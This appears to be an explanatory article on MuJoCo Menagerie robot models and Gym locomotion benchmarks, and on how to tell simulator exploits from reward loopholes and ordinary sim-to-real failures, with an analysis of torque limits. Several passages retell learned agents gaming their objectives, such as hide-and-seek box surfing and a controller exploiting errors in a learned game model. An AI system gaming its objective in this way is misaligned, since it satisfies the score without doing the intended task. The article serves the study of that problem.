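# Realistic robot models in MuJoCo Menagerie and whether they reduce simulator exploits

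## Gym bodies and Menagerie robots

MuJoCo Menagerie is an open library of simulation models of real robots. Google DeepMind curates it and published the first eight models in September 2022. Each model describes a particular machine, such as a Franka arm or a Unitree robot dog, in enough detail for the physics engine MuJoCo to compute how the machine would move. Researchers use the models to train robot controllers in simulation before they risk hardware.

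Much of the research on learning algorithms has used a few walking figures that are far cruder than Menagerie's models and do not represent any real machine. Algorithms have scored very highly with these figures, sometimes through motions that no real machine could perform. Better robot models might leave less room for such motions.

### How a simulated robot learns to move

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, describe it as the problem of how an agent should learn to act so that it collects the most reward from its surroundings. For a walking robot the loop runs many times a second. A policy, which is the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into motor commands, receives the joint angles and speeds and puts out a command for each motor. The simulator advances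 the physics by a small step and hands back one number, the reward for that step. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1 the sum is simply the total reward of the episode, the return, and this is the score that papers usually report. The formula has no term for whether a motion looks sensible or whether the physics behind it is right. If those things matter, they have to enter through the reward or through the simulator.

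The motion that training produces therefore depends on the physics engine, the robot model and the reward. The physics engine determines how forces turn into motion and what happens when a foot meets the floor. The robot model describes one particular machine, and the reward defines the goal. Any of the three can be wrong while the other two are fine.

In 2026, MuJoCo had an engine error that no improvement to a robot model could have fixed. In April, its developers added a new method for computing the rotation of free-floating objects, but under some conditions it increased their energy. They narrowed its use in May and replaced it in July, when Google DeepMind's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that "Spinning free bodies no longer gain energy".

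The other two kinds of error both appeared in the walking tasks of Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The non-profit Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, fixed them in version 5 of those tasks. One robot's right foot had less than half the friction of its left, a mistake in the robot model. The Ant and Humanoid tasks also paid a bonus for being "healthy" on every step, even when the robot was not, a mistake in the reward. A changelog makes it easy to distinguish the kinds of error, but it is hard to tell which one is responsible from a video of a simulated robot skidding along on its side.

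### Where the Gym bodies come from

Gymnasium began as Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks that run on the engine, and six of them use the five walking figures known as the Gym bodies (Humanoid has a second task, standing up). HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged model of a running animal with six driven joints. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, and both move only in a vertical plane. Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has four legs and eight driven joints, while Humanoid has arms, legs and 17 driven joints.

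All five bodies are older than Gym. Duan and colleagues, who published their own versions in the same year, trace the Hopper to work by Murthy and Raibert in 1984 and the Walker to Raibert and Hodgins in 1991. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page credits that body to Wawrzyński's paper on a cat-like robot that learns to run, and its *Humanoid* page credits the Humanoid to a paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov on planning complex movements. The Ant goes back to a paper by Schulman and colleagues on a technique for training policies. Most of these researchers wanted a body that was hard to control, to demonstrate a control or learning method, and didn't need it to be something an engineer could build.

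In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation dates the models to around 2012, before modern robotics took off, and concedes that they "are not realistic relative to actual robot systems". It adds that every release since version 1 has kept the same unrealistic models. The date and the claim that the models stayed the same are both approximate. The Schulman paper that introduced the Ant dates from 2015. A later Gym release changed the Humanoid slightly, but enough that training results from before and after are not comparable, although nobody redesigned the bodies to resemble real robots.

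The rewards are just as spare. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the Ant's reward at each step as

r = 1 (while healthy) + forward speed − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖²,

where a is the list of eight motor commands and F the list of contact forces, which the task clips to a fixed range. "Healthy" means only that the simulation has produced finite numbers and that the centre of the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. An Ant that moves forward at 3 metres per second collects 4 points a step before the penalties, or 4,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's reward is simpler still: forward speed minus a small penalty on the motor commands. Its episode never ends early, whatever position the body is in, and there is no term for which way up it is.

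These bodies have lasted because they make results comparable. Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands by the Farama Foundation's estimate, report returns on them, and a new algorithm can be compared with an old one only if both were tested on the same Ant. An unrealistic body does little harm to such comparisons as long as everyone uses it, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a high return as evidence about robots.

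By version 5, the Foundation judged that established algorithms could solve even the hardest tasks, and it wanted more demanding bodies. Users can now change the robot file for a task with a single argument. The announcement demonstrates this with Menagerie robots, running two quadrupeds, the ANYmal B and the Unitree Go1, in the Ant task and a small humanoid, the Robotis OP3, in the Humanoid task. The reward keeps the same form, so this is almost a controlled experiment in which only the body changes, but the user also has to reset the healthy height range to fit the new robot, and usually the penalty on motor commands.

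### Menagerie since 2022

According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of MuJoCo, the company acquired the engine, until then a commercial product, and made it free in October 2021, then opened the source code in May 2022. MuJoCo reads models in its own XML format, MJCF, and Zakka (2026) recalls in *From Simulation to Reality* that no curated collection of MJCF files existed before 2022. A researcher who needed a particular robot would search GitHub for a model someone else had made, then had to judge whether it resembled the hardware, whether the licence allowed its use, and whether anyone trying to repeat the work would find the same file. Robots in URDF, the description format common in other robotics software, were easier to find, but they were spread across hundreds of repositories and varied in quality.

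Kevin Zakka and Yuval Tassa are the library's named authors, together with its outside contributors. Tassa, of Google DeepMind, is also the first author of the paper behind the Gym Humanoid. The release came on 7 September 2022, the day on which Google DeepMind also put out version 2.2.2 of the engine. Google DeepMind's *Models* page from that period shows all eight robots:

- four walking machines: Agility's Cassie, the Unitree A1, and the ANYmal B and C
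- two arms: the Franka Emika Panda and the Universal Robots UR5e
- the Shadow Hand and a Robotiq gripper

The stated aim has stayed the same since. Google DeepMind's *Model Gallery* begins, "A physics simulator is only as good as the model it is simulating", and warns that the engine's many modelling options make it easy to produce a bad model.

By the time of Zakka's thesis in May 2026, the library had 65 entries. Arms are the largest group, with 22, followed by 12 humanoids, 9 quadrupeds and bipeds, 8 hands and grippers, 6 mobile manipulators (arms on a moving base), 5 educational or biological models, 2 aerial vehicles and one two-armed platform. The humanoids, quadrupeds and bipeds are the models comparable to the Gym bodies, and they make up about a third of the collection. They include the Unitree G1 and H1 humanoids, the Berkeley Humanoid, the Booster T1, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and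 the Go1 and Go2 quadrupeds.

Zakka lists provenance first among the library's design principles. Every model's geometry must come from the robot's manufacturer, through either design files the company supplied or a description in its public repository. If a model proves wrong, someone can then correct the error at its source instead of tuning around it in one laboratory's private copy. Each model has a licence file and a README that describes how it was generated, the hardware revision it represents and its known limitations. A central changelog records modifications. Researchers can also cite the exact version of the repository used in an experiment, so that readers load the same robot. This matters for any claim about simulated behaviour, because two models of the same robot may have different physics.

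Weights & Biases' *DeepMind Releases MuJoCo Menagerie, Collection Of Simulated Robots For MuJoCo* noted at the launch that the project was asking for contributors to fix and improve models or add new ones. Franka, Flexiv, I2RT and PAL Robotics now contribute and maintain models of their own robots in the repository, and some companies have released the shape files under permissive licences for that purpose. The quality of these models now depends on the company that knows the hardware rather than on whoever last worked on a community version. Three of the four companies are known mainly for arms, and only PAL Robotics, whose Talos is in the library, is known for a walking humanoid, so upkeep by manufacturers helps the walking models less than the list of names might suggest.

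Zakka reports that the library had about 3,400 GitHub stars and 66 citing works in early 2026, and calls it the default source of models for most MuJoCo-based robotics research. This is an author's judgement of their own library, and the figures show wide use but not a majority. Better evidence is that three other simulation projects, Drake, Newton and Isaac Lab, each added support for loading MJCF files in the years after the release. Zakka credits this partly to the large stock of good files in that format, but grants that it is not proof.

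### What a model file specifies

An MJCF file is plain text. It sets out the robot as a tree of parts, with each part nested inside the one that carries it, and gives their physical properties and the shapes that can collide. The smallest example in Google DeepMind's *Overview* is a loose box above a floor, and the part of the file that describes the box, leaving out its colour, amounts to this:

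```xml
<body pos="0 0 1">
  <joint type="free"/>
  <geom size=".1 .2 .3" type="box"/>
</body>
```

A body is a rigid part with mass, and this one starts one metre up. A joint lets the body move relative to its parent. A "free" joint lets it move and rotate freely, while a robot's knee would have a hinge. A geom is a shape fixed to the body. Here a single box is used for both drawing and collisions, whereas Menagerie models use separate shapes for each. A robot also needs actuators, which turn a control signal into a force or torque at a joint.

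The excerpt gives no mass for the box, so MuJoCo calculates it from the shape and a default density of 1,000, which in metric units is the density of water. The three sizes are half-lengths, so the box measures 0.2 by 0.4 by 0.6 metres and has a mass of 48 kilograms. Friction, gravity and the time step also have defaults. Defaults keep files short, but they also mean that a model can run smoothly with values that nobody chose for it. Some defaults are zero, including those for joint friction and motor inertia. Menagerie's conventions call for explicit values for such joint and motor properties. These values describe the robot as designed. Matching them to one particular machine, with its wear and replaced parts, takes a further step called system identification.

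### From model files to trained policies

Training a policy on a Menagerie robot also requires a task, a reward and a learning algorithm, which two open-source libraries now supply. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one, which takes its robots directly from Menagerie and simulates thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. The walking tasks cover three quadrupeds (the Go1, Spot and Google's Barkour) and five humanoids. In most of these tasks the policy has to follow joystick-style commands for speed and turning, whereas in Gym it has to go forward as fast as possible. Training a Go1 to walk on flat ground took under five minutes on two consumer graphics cards, and the team put policies onto six kinds of real robot in less than eight weeks.

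In Playground, each task is one self-contained program, which is quick to alter but leads to a lot of copying between robots. The newer library, *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), splits a task into reusable pieces for rewards, observations and random disturbances, so that one piece can serve several robots. It comes with three robots adapted from Menagerie: the G1 humanoid, the Go1 and a low-cost arm called the YAM. A policy trained on "the Menagerie G1" may therefore have learned on an edited copy of the file.

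Both libraries exist partly because training often goes wrong. The Playground paper observes that reinforcement learning excels at finding policies that collect reward, but that these policies often behave irregularly in unexpected ways. It proposes faster training, so that the designer can correct the reward and try again within minutes. This approach treats odd behaviour mainly as a problem with the reward. Zakka's thesis adds that an error in any term of the model file changes "the dynamics the policy learns to exploit", and that the policy may then fail on the real robot for reasons unrelated to the learning algorithm.

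A policy can exploit correct dynamics as well as faulty ones; a sound gait, for example, exploits gravity and the grip of the floor. A more accurate model file therefore changes what the policy exploits but doesn't stop it from exploiting. It is unclear how much of the strange behaviour of simulated robots would disappear if the errors in the file were fixed, and how much the same reward would produce in any body.

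## When a high return counts as a simulator exploit

One way to tell wrong physics from a carelessly designed reward is to run the policy on the real robot and compare its score with its score in simulation, using the same reward function. If the policy scores as high on the real robot, the physics was good enough and the designer should change the reward.

### One policy, two returns

Let J_sim(π) be the expected return of a policy π in simulation, averaged over starting positions and any other randomness, and let J_real(π) be its expected return on the real robot. The gap between them is

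G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π).

A policy is a simulator exploit if it relies on a physical error in the simulator that makes its return higher there than on the real robot. The gap in return alone doesn't prove this, since a late sensor reading or a worn gearbox can also lower the return on the real robot. One check is to correct the suspected error in simulation and rerun the old policy without retraining. If the return stays high, the policy did not need the error. If it drops, a second check is to train a new policy with the error corrected. If the new policy recovers the old score with much the same motion, the error gave no advantage and the old policy was just tuned to the incorrect physics. If repeated training never recovers the score, the error was probably the source of the extra return.

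Small gaps between simulation and reality are normal, and performance can be better in either. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), the Minitaur, a small quadruped, galloped at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality, and trotted at 0.50 in simulation and 0.60 in reality. Speed is not quite the same as return, but it would be odd to call the gallop an exploit over a 12% loss of speed. The definition sets no threshold, so anyone who uses it has to say how large a gap counts.

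J_real does not exist for Gym bodies such as HalfCheetah, because nobody has built them. The nearest substitute is the return that the same imaginary body would earn under correct physics. That comparison can expose an engine that creates energy or lets a foot sink through the floor, but it can't show that the motors are too strong, because an imaginary body has whatever strength its file specifies. A Menagerie model describes a real robot, so its motor strengths and masses can be right or wrong, and a laboratory with the robot can measure the gap.

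### Why the best simulated policy is overrated

A gait's simulated return is its true return plus an error that varies between gaits. Even if the errors are favourable as often as unfavourable, the gait with the highest simulated return probably has a favourable one. An algorithm that chooses the highest score therefore tends to select gaits that benefit from the simulator's flaws, even if it doesn't search for them.

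Suppose that every candidate gait would earn exactly 10 on the real robot, and that the simulation adds a normally distributed error with mean zero to each. The best simulated return is then, on average,

10 + σcₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and cₙ is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws cₙ is about 2.51, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85.

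| Standard deviation of error | Candidate gaits | Best simulated return (average) | Its return on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 13.9 | 10 |

Halving the error halves the overestimate, from 5 to 2.5. Searching a hundred times as many gaits then reverses about half of that reduction. Getting back to 15 would take roughly two million candidates, so the model's accuracy matters more than the size of the search, although reinforcement learning searches on a very large scale.

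The example assumes that the errors are independent, which is unrealistic for gaits. Two gaits that drag the same foot share the same friction error, so a thousand slight variations on one gait give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an error that raises the return. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the overestimate shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a standard deviation of 2, 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.75, the best simulated return is about 12.5, the same as if the errors were independent and half as large. On the other hand, training does not draw gaits at random but moves step by step towards higher returns. If an error grows as the motion becomes more extreme, training can keep increasing it over many steps. The normal distribution also leaves out rare faults that raise the return enormously, such as a contact that launches the robot into the air.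 The average error may not be zero either, since a model without motor limits overestimates the return of almost every gait.

Real gaits also differ in quality. Suppose their true returns have a standard deviation of 2 around 10, independently of the simulator's errors. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 2, the gait that scores best in simulation out of 100 gets about 17.1 there and 13.5 on the robot. If the errors' standard deviation falls to 1, it gets about 15.6 in simulation and 14.5 on the robot. The more accurate simulator gives a lower top score but a gait that works better on the robot, so judging a simulator by the returns people achieve in it can be misleading.

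Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimization bias. They treat the uncertain physical parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, as a random draw ξ. Training uses n such draws, each of which gives one version of the simulator. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average return over the n versions, the bias is

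b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0.

The left-hand term is the average score reported in training, and the right-hand term is the best score any single policy could achieve across all possible versions. The bias b cannot be negative because, on any sample, the policy chosen for that sample scores at least as well as θ*, the policy that is best across all versions. Averaged over many samples, the score of θ* is the right-hand term, so the left-hand term is at least as large. This holds even when the parameter errors are unbiased, and the bias shrinks as n grows.

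This quantity is close to G but not identical. It compares training on a few simulators with performance across the whole family of simulators, and it applies to the real robot only if the robot resembles a member of that family. If every simulator in the family omits the same effect, such as motor heating, sampling more of them will not reveal the omission.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real balancing machines. One keeps a ball in the centre of a tilting plate, and the other keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single nominal model, with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in every trial with the pole and in all but two with the ball. Most policies trained with domain randomization, on many versions of the simulator, transferred directly. The nominal-model policies' failures on hardware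 don't show that they had exploited errors in the simulator. They may have found a sound way to balance that worked only with the manufacturer's values. Menagerie models are also nominal models, so either way the result is a warning about using one alone.

### A gap measured on a real quadruped

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured simulated and real returns for a four-legged robot made from a kit. Each of its eight motors followed a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. In each of ten runs, they optimized the gait in simulation and then tested the best one on the robot. The best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 in reality, about two-thirds less.

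Because each gait was set by only two numbers, the team could map every gait, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulation had four high-scoring regions, while the robot seemed to have one, and only a small zone scored well in both. The best gaits covered about 1,500 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, but the optimizer often chose gaits from regions where only the simulated robot moved well.

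Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to contact models that could not reproduce slipping precisely, and add that unstable gaits magnify small inaccuracies. A gait that travels further because the simulated foot slips incorrectly is a simulator exploit, whereas an unstable gait may fail on the robot without having benefited from the error in simulation. Their experiment does not show how much of the 883 millimetre gap comes from each cause.

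Their remedy, the transferability approach, does not change the simulator. A transferability function scores each gait by how closely its simulated motion matches its real motion. The team estimated this function from about ten trials on the robot and searched for gaits with both high simulated return and high estimated transferability. Every 20 generations, they tested the gait that differed most from the rest and updated the estimate. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality. On the real robot, they went further than those from any other method tested, including optimization on the robot itself with 20 trials, but did not reach the 1,500-millimetre optimum.

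The approach works because it is easier to recognize where a simulator goes wrong than to build one that is right everywhere. In many simulators, robots leap unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would reject those motions. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) also uses real trials to correct for the simulator, but it uses the measured returns to choose the parameter ranges for training. The quadruped's map implies that a robot model may be accurate for nearly every gait and still be badly wrong for the one that training selects.

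### Four faults with different cures

| Case | What is wrong | Simulated return | What cures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fault | The engine computes motion or contact wrongly | Too high | A corrected engine |
| Robot-model error | The file misdescribes the machine | Too high | A better robot model |
| Reward loophole | The reward pays for unwanted behaviour | High and physically correct | A better reward |
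| Ordinary transfer failure | The policy cannot cope with some difference between simulation and robot | Not inflated | Often domain randomization or better sensing |

Simulator exploits come from faults in the physics engine and errors in the robot model, and a better robot model removes only those caused by model errors. It may also prevent some ordinary transfer failures, such as a robot losing its balance because the model had the wrong mass, but these are not exploits if the error had not inflated the return in simulation.

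Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, describe causes that fit most of these rows. Simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, a robot-model error that encourages overly aggressive policies, which become unstable on hardware. Numerical solvers distort impacts and energy conservation, which is an engine fault. Policies that learned from perfect sensor readings are brittle when the readings are noisy and delayed. This is usually an ordinary transfer failure, because with suitable training the same gait would have earned as high a return in a simulation with realistic sensors.

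Published accounts do not always separate the engine from the model. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, including a game of hide-and-seek played in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to climb on a box and surf it over to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the game's designers traced it to the way the agents moved, which let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The engine may have computed the motion correctly for such a body, so the fault lies in the model. The hiders also learned to push a ramp through a wall by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle. That was a failure of contact physics, and the cause could have been the engine's method or the contact settings in the model file.

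The same collection includes a clear example of an engine fault, although the engine was a neural network trained to imitate the computer game Doom. A controller trained inside the imitation learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from ever completing a fireball. Moving that way does not have this effect in the real game, so the controller's score depended entirely on the network's mistake.

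Perfect physics does not prevent reward loopholes. Dharna and colleagues also retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator on real circuit boards. One high-scoring circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. There was no simulator to exploit, but the scoring rule accepted any output that looked stable for two milliseconds. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a reward term meant to stop a quadruped from staying in one place and collecting the full reward for smooth motion and for feet that do not slip. That loophole does not depend on a simulator error, because a real robot can also stand still.

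### Hard cases

Suppose a reward pays a quadruped only for forward speed, and the robot learns to shuffle along without lifting its feet. If it shuffles equally well across the laboratory floor, its gap is about zero and the shuffle is a reward loophole, however silly it looks. Designers expect this sort of behaviour and write rewards against it. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a penalty for each foot, proportional to

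(foot height − target height)² × √(horizontal foot speed),

so that a foot costs most when it moves quickly at the wrong height. The purpose is to make the robot lift its feet even when it trains on flat ground. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives large weights to foot clearance and time in the air for the same reason. The Ant reward has no such terms, so a Go1 in the Ant task could shuffle however accurate its model was.

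Stopping a behavior by changing the reward does not prove that the physics was sound, because a reward term can also suppress a simulator exploit. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) describes a robot that often stamped its feet rapidly while squatting before a jump. The researchers added a small reward for keeping the feet on the ground and a penalty for frequent changes of contact. The stamping may have been harmless, or it may have exploited an error in the simulated contacts. Running the stamping policy on the real robot would have shown which.

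The same motion can be a success, a loophole or a simulator exploit, depending on what the designer wanted and whether the real robot could perform it. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) uses adjustable reward terms to make the two-legged robot Cassie walk, run, skip or hop. A hop is a success when the designer requested it. Under a reward for walking, the same hop would be a loophole if the real robot could perform it, and a simulator exploit if it worked only because the simulated legs were too strong.

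Policies that learn on hardware cannot be simulator exploits, because their training return is measured on the real robot. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a quadruped learned to walk this way in two hours. In *Learning to Exploit Elastic Actuators for Quadruped Locomotion* (2022), a real robot called bert learned gaits that store and release energy in its springs, although the reward had no term for springs. The word "exploit" in that title refers to using physical springs, which gives the robot a real benefit.

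It is less clear whether a simulated humanoid that travels on its hips is exploiting the simulator. Batra and colleagues were searching for varied gaits rather than just fast ones, and removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to glide on its hips with its torso and hands in the air. The case also appears in *AI Finds A Way*. Dharna and colleagues list it among exploits of the environment and refer to bugs in the engine's code, but they don't identify any false physics. The glide is a way of moving that the old rule happened to forbid, unless it depends on floor friction or motor strength that a real machine could not have.

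The best-known video of a Gym robot behaving unexpectedly may not show a high-return policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes a HalfCheetah that moves forward on its back. Irpan guesses that the policy first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that one large push produced a backflip worth slightly more. In this account, once the robot reliably landed on its back, learning to slide from there was easier than learning to get up and run. The default rules allowed the HalfCheetah to do this, but *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) notes that they end the episode when a Hopper, Walker2d or Humanoid falls.

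Irpan regards the motion as a poor local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though much better ones exist, rather than as reward hacking. Reward hacking would mean earning more reward than the intended solution. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) indirectly supports this reading. HalfCheetah policies from PPO, a standard training algorithm, always ran with the head down, while the paper's method found much faster policies with the head down, up or level. Both methods used the same body and reward, so PPO's policies were slower because of how it searched for them.

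The HalfCheetah's sliding on its back is therefore a weak example of a simulator exploit, because it earns less than running and can be explained without assuming wrong physics. A very fast upright gait is a more plausible candidate, even though it looks far more sensible, because it earns the high return and may need more torque at high speed than a real motor could deliver.

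## Torque limits and the speed at which motors can deliver them

A simulated gait may require more torque than a robot's motors can produce, or require torque at a speed where real motors can deliver little. The Gym Ant allows both. Menagerie models have torque limits that suit the real machine, but a fixed limit applies equally at every speed.

### How a command becomes torque

As MuJoCo's *XML Reference* explains, the engine first clips a policy's command u to the actuator's control range. It then computes a force,

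f = gain × u + bias,

clips f to the force range, and multiplies it by a number called the gear to get the torque at the joint. Because the gear comes last, a force range of 24 with a gear of 2 allows 48 newton metres (N m).

The Gym bodies use the simplest actuator, a "motor" with a gain of 1 and no bias, so the torque is just the gear times the command. Many robot models use a position actuator instead. Its command is a target angle, and

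f = kₚ(u − q) − kᵥω,

where q is the joint's angle, ω is its speed, kₚ is the position feedback gain and kᵥ is the actuator's damping. The control range then limits only the target angle. If the target is far from the current angle, nothing but the force range prevents an enormous torque, and MuJoCo applies no force range unless the file sets one.

The Ant's motors have a control range of ±1 and a gear of 150, so each of the eight joints can exert up to 150 N m. The Farama Foundation labels the ±1 command itself as a torque in newton metres and leaves out the gear, which makes the actual limit easy to miss. A tutorial for MuJoCo Blueprints, a Python toolkit for building models, uses the same motor values in its own Ant. Its author found the legs "a bit twitchy" and steadied them by adding armature and damping rather than weakening the motors.

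Menagerie's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists two model files for the Unitree Go2, a standard one and one for MJX, the version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. The documentation of MotrixSim, another simulator, includes a copy of the MJX file. In that copy, the force range is ±24 N m on all twelve joints, with no gear. The position gain kₚ is 50, so a target one radian away produces a command of 50 N m, which the force range limits to 24 N m.

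For the Unitree G1 humanoid, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, give separate limits for driving a joint and for braking it.

| Body | Joints | Peak torque (N m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gym Ant | All eight | 150 |
| Gym Humanoid | Forward hip swing | 120 |
| Gym Humanoid | Knees | 80 |
| Go2 | All twelve | 24 |
| G1 | Knees, hip pitch and hip roll | 111 driving, 131 braking |
| G1 | Ankles, shoulders and elbows | 24.8 driving, 31.9 braking |

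The Humanoid's torque limits come from a control range of ±0.4 and gears of 300 at the hip and 200 at the knee. Its strongest joints produce about as much torque as the G1's, so peak torque alone doesn't make the Humanoid unrealistic. The Ant's peak torque is unrealistic because the Ant weighs so little.

### The Ant's strength for its size

A fair comparison divides peak torque by body weight times leg length:

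s = τ / (m g L),

where τ is the peak torque, m the mass, g the strength of gravity and L the length of the leg. If s is 1, a single joint can just hold up the whole body at the end of a straight, horizontal leg.

The Ant's mass follows from its shapes and their density, which MuJoCo Blueprints sets to 5 kilograms per cubic metre, about four times that of air. The torso is a sphere with a radius of 25 centimetres, so its mass is

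5 × (4/3)π × 0.25³ = 0.327 kg.

Each leg consists of three capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. An Ant-derived file on Hugging Face shows a radius of 8 centimetres and segments that run 0.2 or 0.4 metres along each of two axes, which makes them 0.283 or 0.566 metres long. A capsule of radius r and length l has a mass of

5 × (πr²l + (4/3)πr³).

Two short capsules and one long one have a combined mass of 0.146 kilograms. With four legs the total is 0.911 kilograms, which agrees with the Farama Foundation's figure of 910.88 grams. The innermost capsule doesn't move relative to the torso, so the moving part of the leg is 0.283 + 0.566 = 0.849 metres long.

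The Go2's parts add up to 15.21 kilograms, and its thigh and calf are 0.213 metres each. The two ratios are

Ant: 150 / (0.911 × 9.81 × 0.849) ≈ 19.8

Go2: 24 / (15.21 × 9.81 × 0.426) ≈ 0.38

For its size, an Ant joint is about 52 times as strong as a Go2 joint. The Go2's exact torque limit hardly matters, since doubling it would still leave the Ant joint 26 times as strong.

One Go2 joint can carry the robot's whole weight only if the foot is within about 16 centimetres of the joint horizontally, so the robot has to keep its feet roughly under its body and share the load between its legs. An Ant can push off from a leg stretched straight out, or throw its whole body forward with one leg while the other three trail. An Ant joint that turns one radian at full torque does 150 joules of work, enough to lift the Ant almost 17 metres, although the joint's large armature and damping absorb part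 of that energy. A Go2 joint does 24 joules over the same angle, enough to lift the Go2 16 centimetres.

The Ant's reward does little to discourage this. Its penalty depends on the square of the command, so driving one joint at a tenth of full strength subtracts 0.005 points per step, while staying healthy adds 1 point. A tenth of full strength is 15 N m, enough to hold up two Ants at the end of a straight leg. The episode ends if the torso rises above one metre, which discourages high jumps but still lets the Ant gain reward from long, flat bounds.

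No engineer could build a machine weighing less than a kilogram with joints that exert 150 N m, so a policy that depends on such joints has learned nothing useful about moving a real robot. At low speed, a torque limit like the Go2's rules out motions that depend on this much torque.

### What a fixed limit still allows

A force range limits a joint's torque but not its mechanical power, which is torque times speed. A joint that exerts 24 N m while turning at 30 radians per second delivers 720 watts, enough to lift the whole Go2 at nearly 5 metres per second. At 60 radians per second, the same force range would allow 1,440 watts.

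In the Go2 file, joint damping happens to prevent this. The damping is 2 N m for each radian per second, and the force range doesn't limit it. At 30 radians per second it would resist with 60 N m, so the motor can't drive the joint faster than 12 radians per second by itself. MotrixSim also has a Go1 file with almost the same force range, ±23.7 N m, but a damping of only 0.5. Ignoring friction, that motor still has 8.7 N m to spare at 30 radians per second and could keep accelerating the joint to about 47. Two robots with nearly equal torque limits can therefore have very different top speeds in simulation, and comparing only their force ranges wouldn't reveal the difference.

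Heavy damping is a poor substitute for a model of the motor. It resists motion whichever way the motor pushes, so if a hard landing spins a Go2 joint at 30 radians per second, the damping and the motor together can brake it with 84 N m. It also doesn't match the drag in a real motor. Wang and colleagues use a damping of 0.06 for the G1's smaller leg motor, whose peak torque is about the same as the Go2's torque limit.

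### Why torque falls with speed

An electric motor also acts as a generator. As it turns, it produces a voltage that opposes the supply, and less of the supply is left to push current through the windings. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* derives the consequences from two equations:

v = iR + Kω

τ = Ki

Here v is the supply voltage, i the current, R the resistance of the windings, ω the speed and K a constant of the motor. Solving the first equation for the current and putting it into the second gives

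τ = (K/R)(v − Kω).

At standstill the torque is τ₀ = Kv/R, called the stall torque. It falls in a straight line to zero at the no-load speed, ω₀ = v/K, so the same result can be written as

τ = τ₀(1 − ω/ω₀).

The motor also has a maximum current, which caps the torque at τ_max = K·i_max. The torque-speed envelope is therefore flat at low speeds and begins to slope at the corner speed,

ω_c = ω₀(1 − τ_max/τ₀).

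A fixed force range of τ_max agrees with the motor up to this corner. Beyond it, the simulated joint has an excess of

τ_max − τ₀(1 − ω/ω₀),

which grows until the no-load speed. Past that speed, the supply can't drive the motor forwards at all, and all of the simulated driving torque is fictitious. Braking is different, because the generated voltage then helps to drive the current. A real motor can brake with its full torque at speeds where it can barely accelerate.

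Wang and colleagues use a similar envelope in their G1 simulation, where each motor has a corner speed and a zero-torque speed. For the knee, these are 14.5 and 22.7 radians per second. The table compares the envelope with a fixed limit of the same peak torque, before friction.

| Knee speed (rad/s) | Torque within the envelope (N m) | Power within the envelope (W) | Power under a fixed limit (W) |
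|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 111 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| 14.5 | 111 | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| 18.6 | 55.5 | 1,030 | 2,060 |
| 22.7 | 0 | 0 | 2,520 |

The two models are identical up to 14.5 radians per second, so a walking policy that stays below that speed would gain nothing from the fixed limit, but a sprint or a backflip might. The speed above which the available torque falls also differs a great deal between motors. The G1's ankle motor can deliver its full 24.8 N m up to almost 31 radians per second, which is more than 720 watts. Whether a joint can reach 720 watts therefore depends on its motor.

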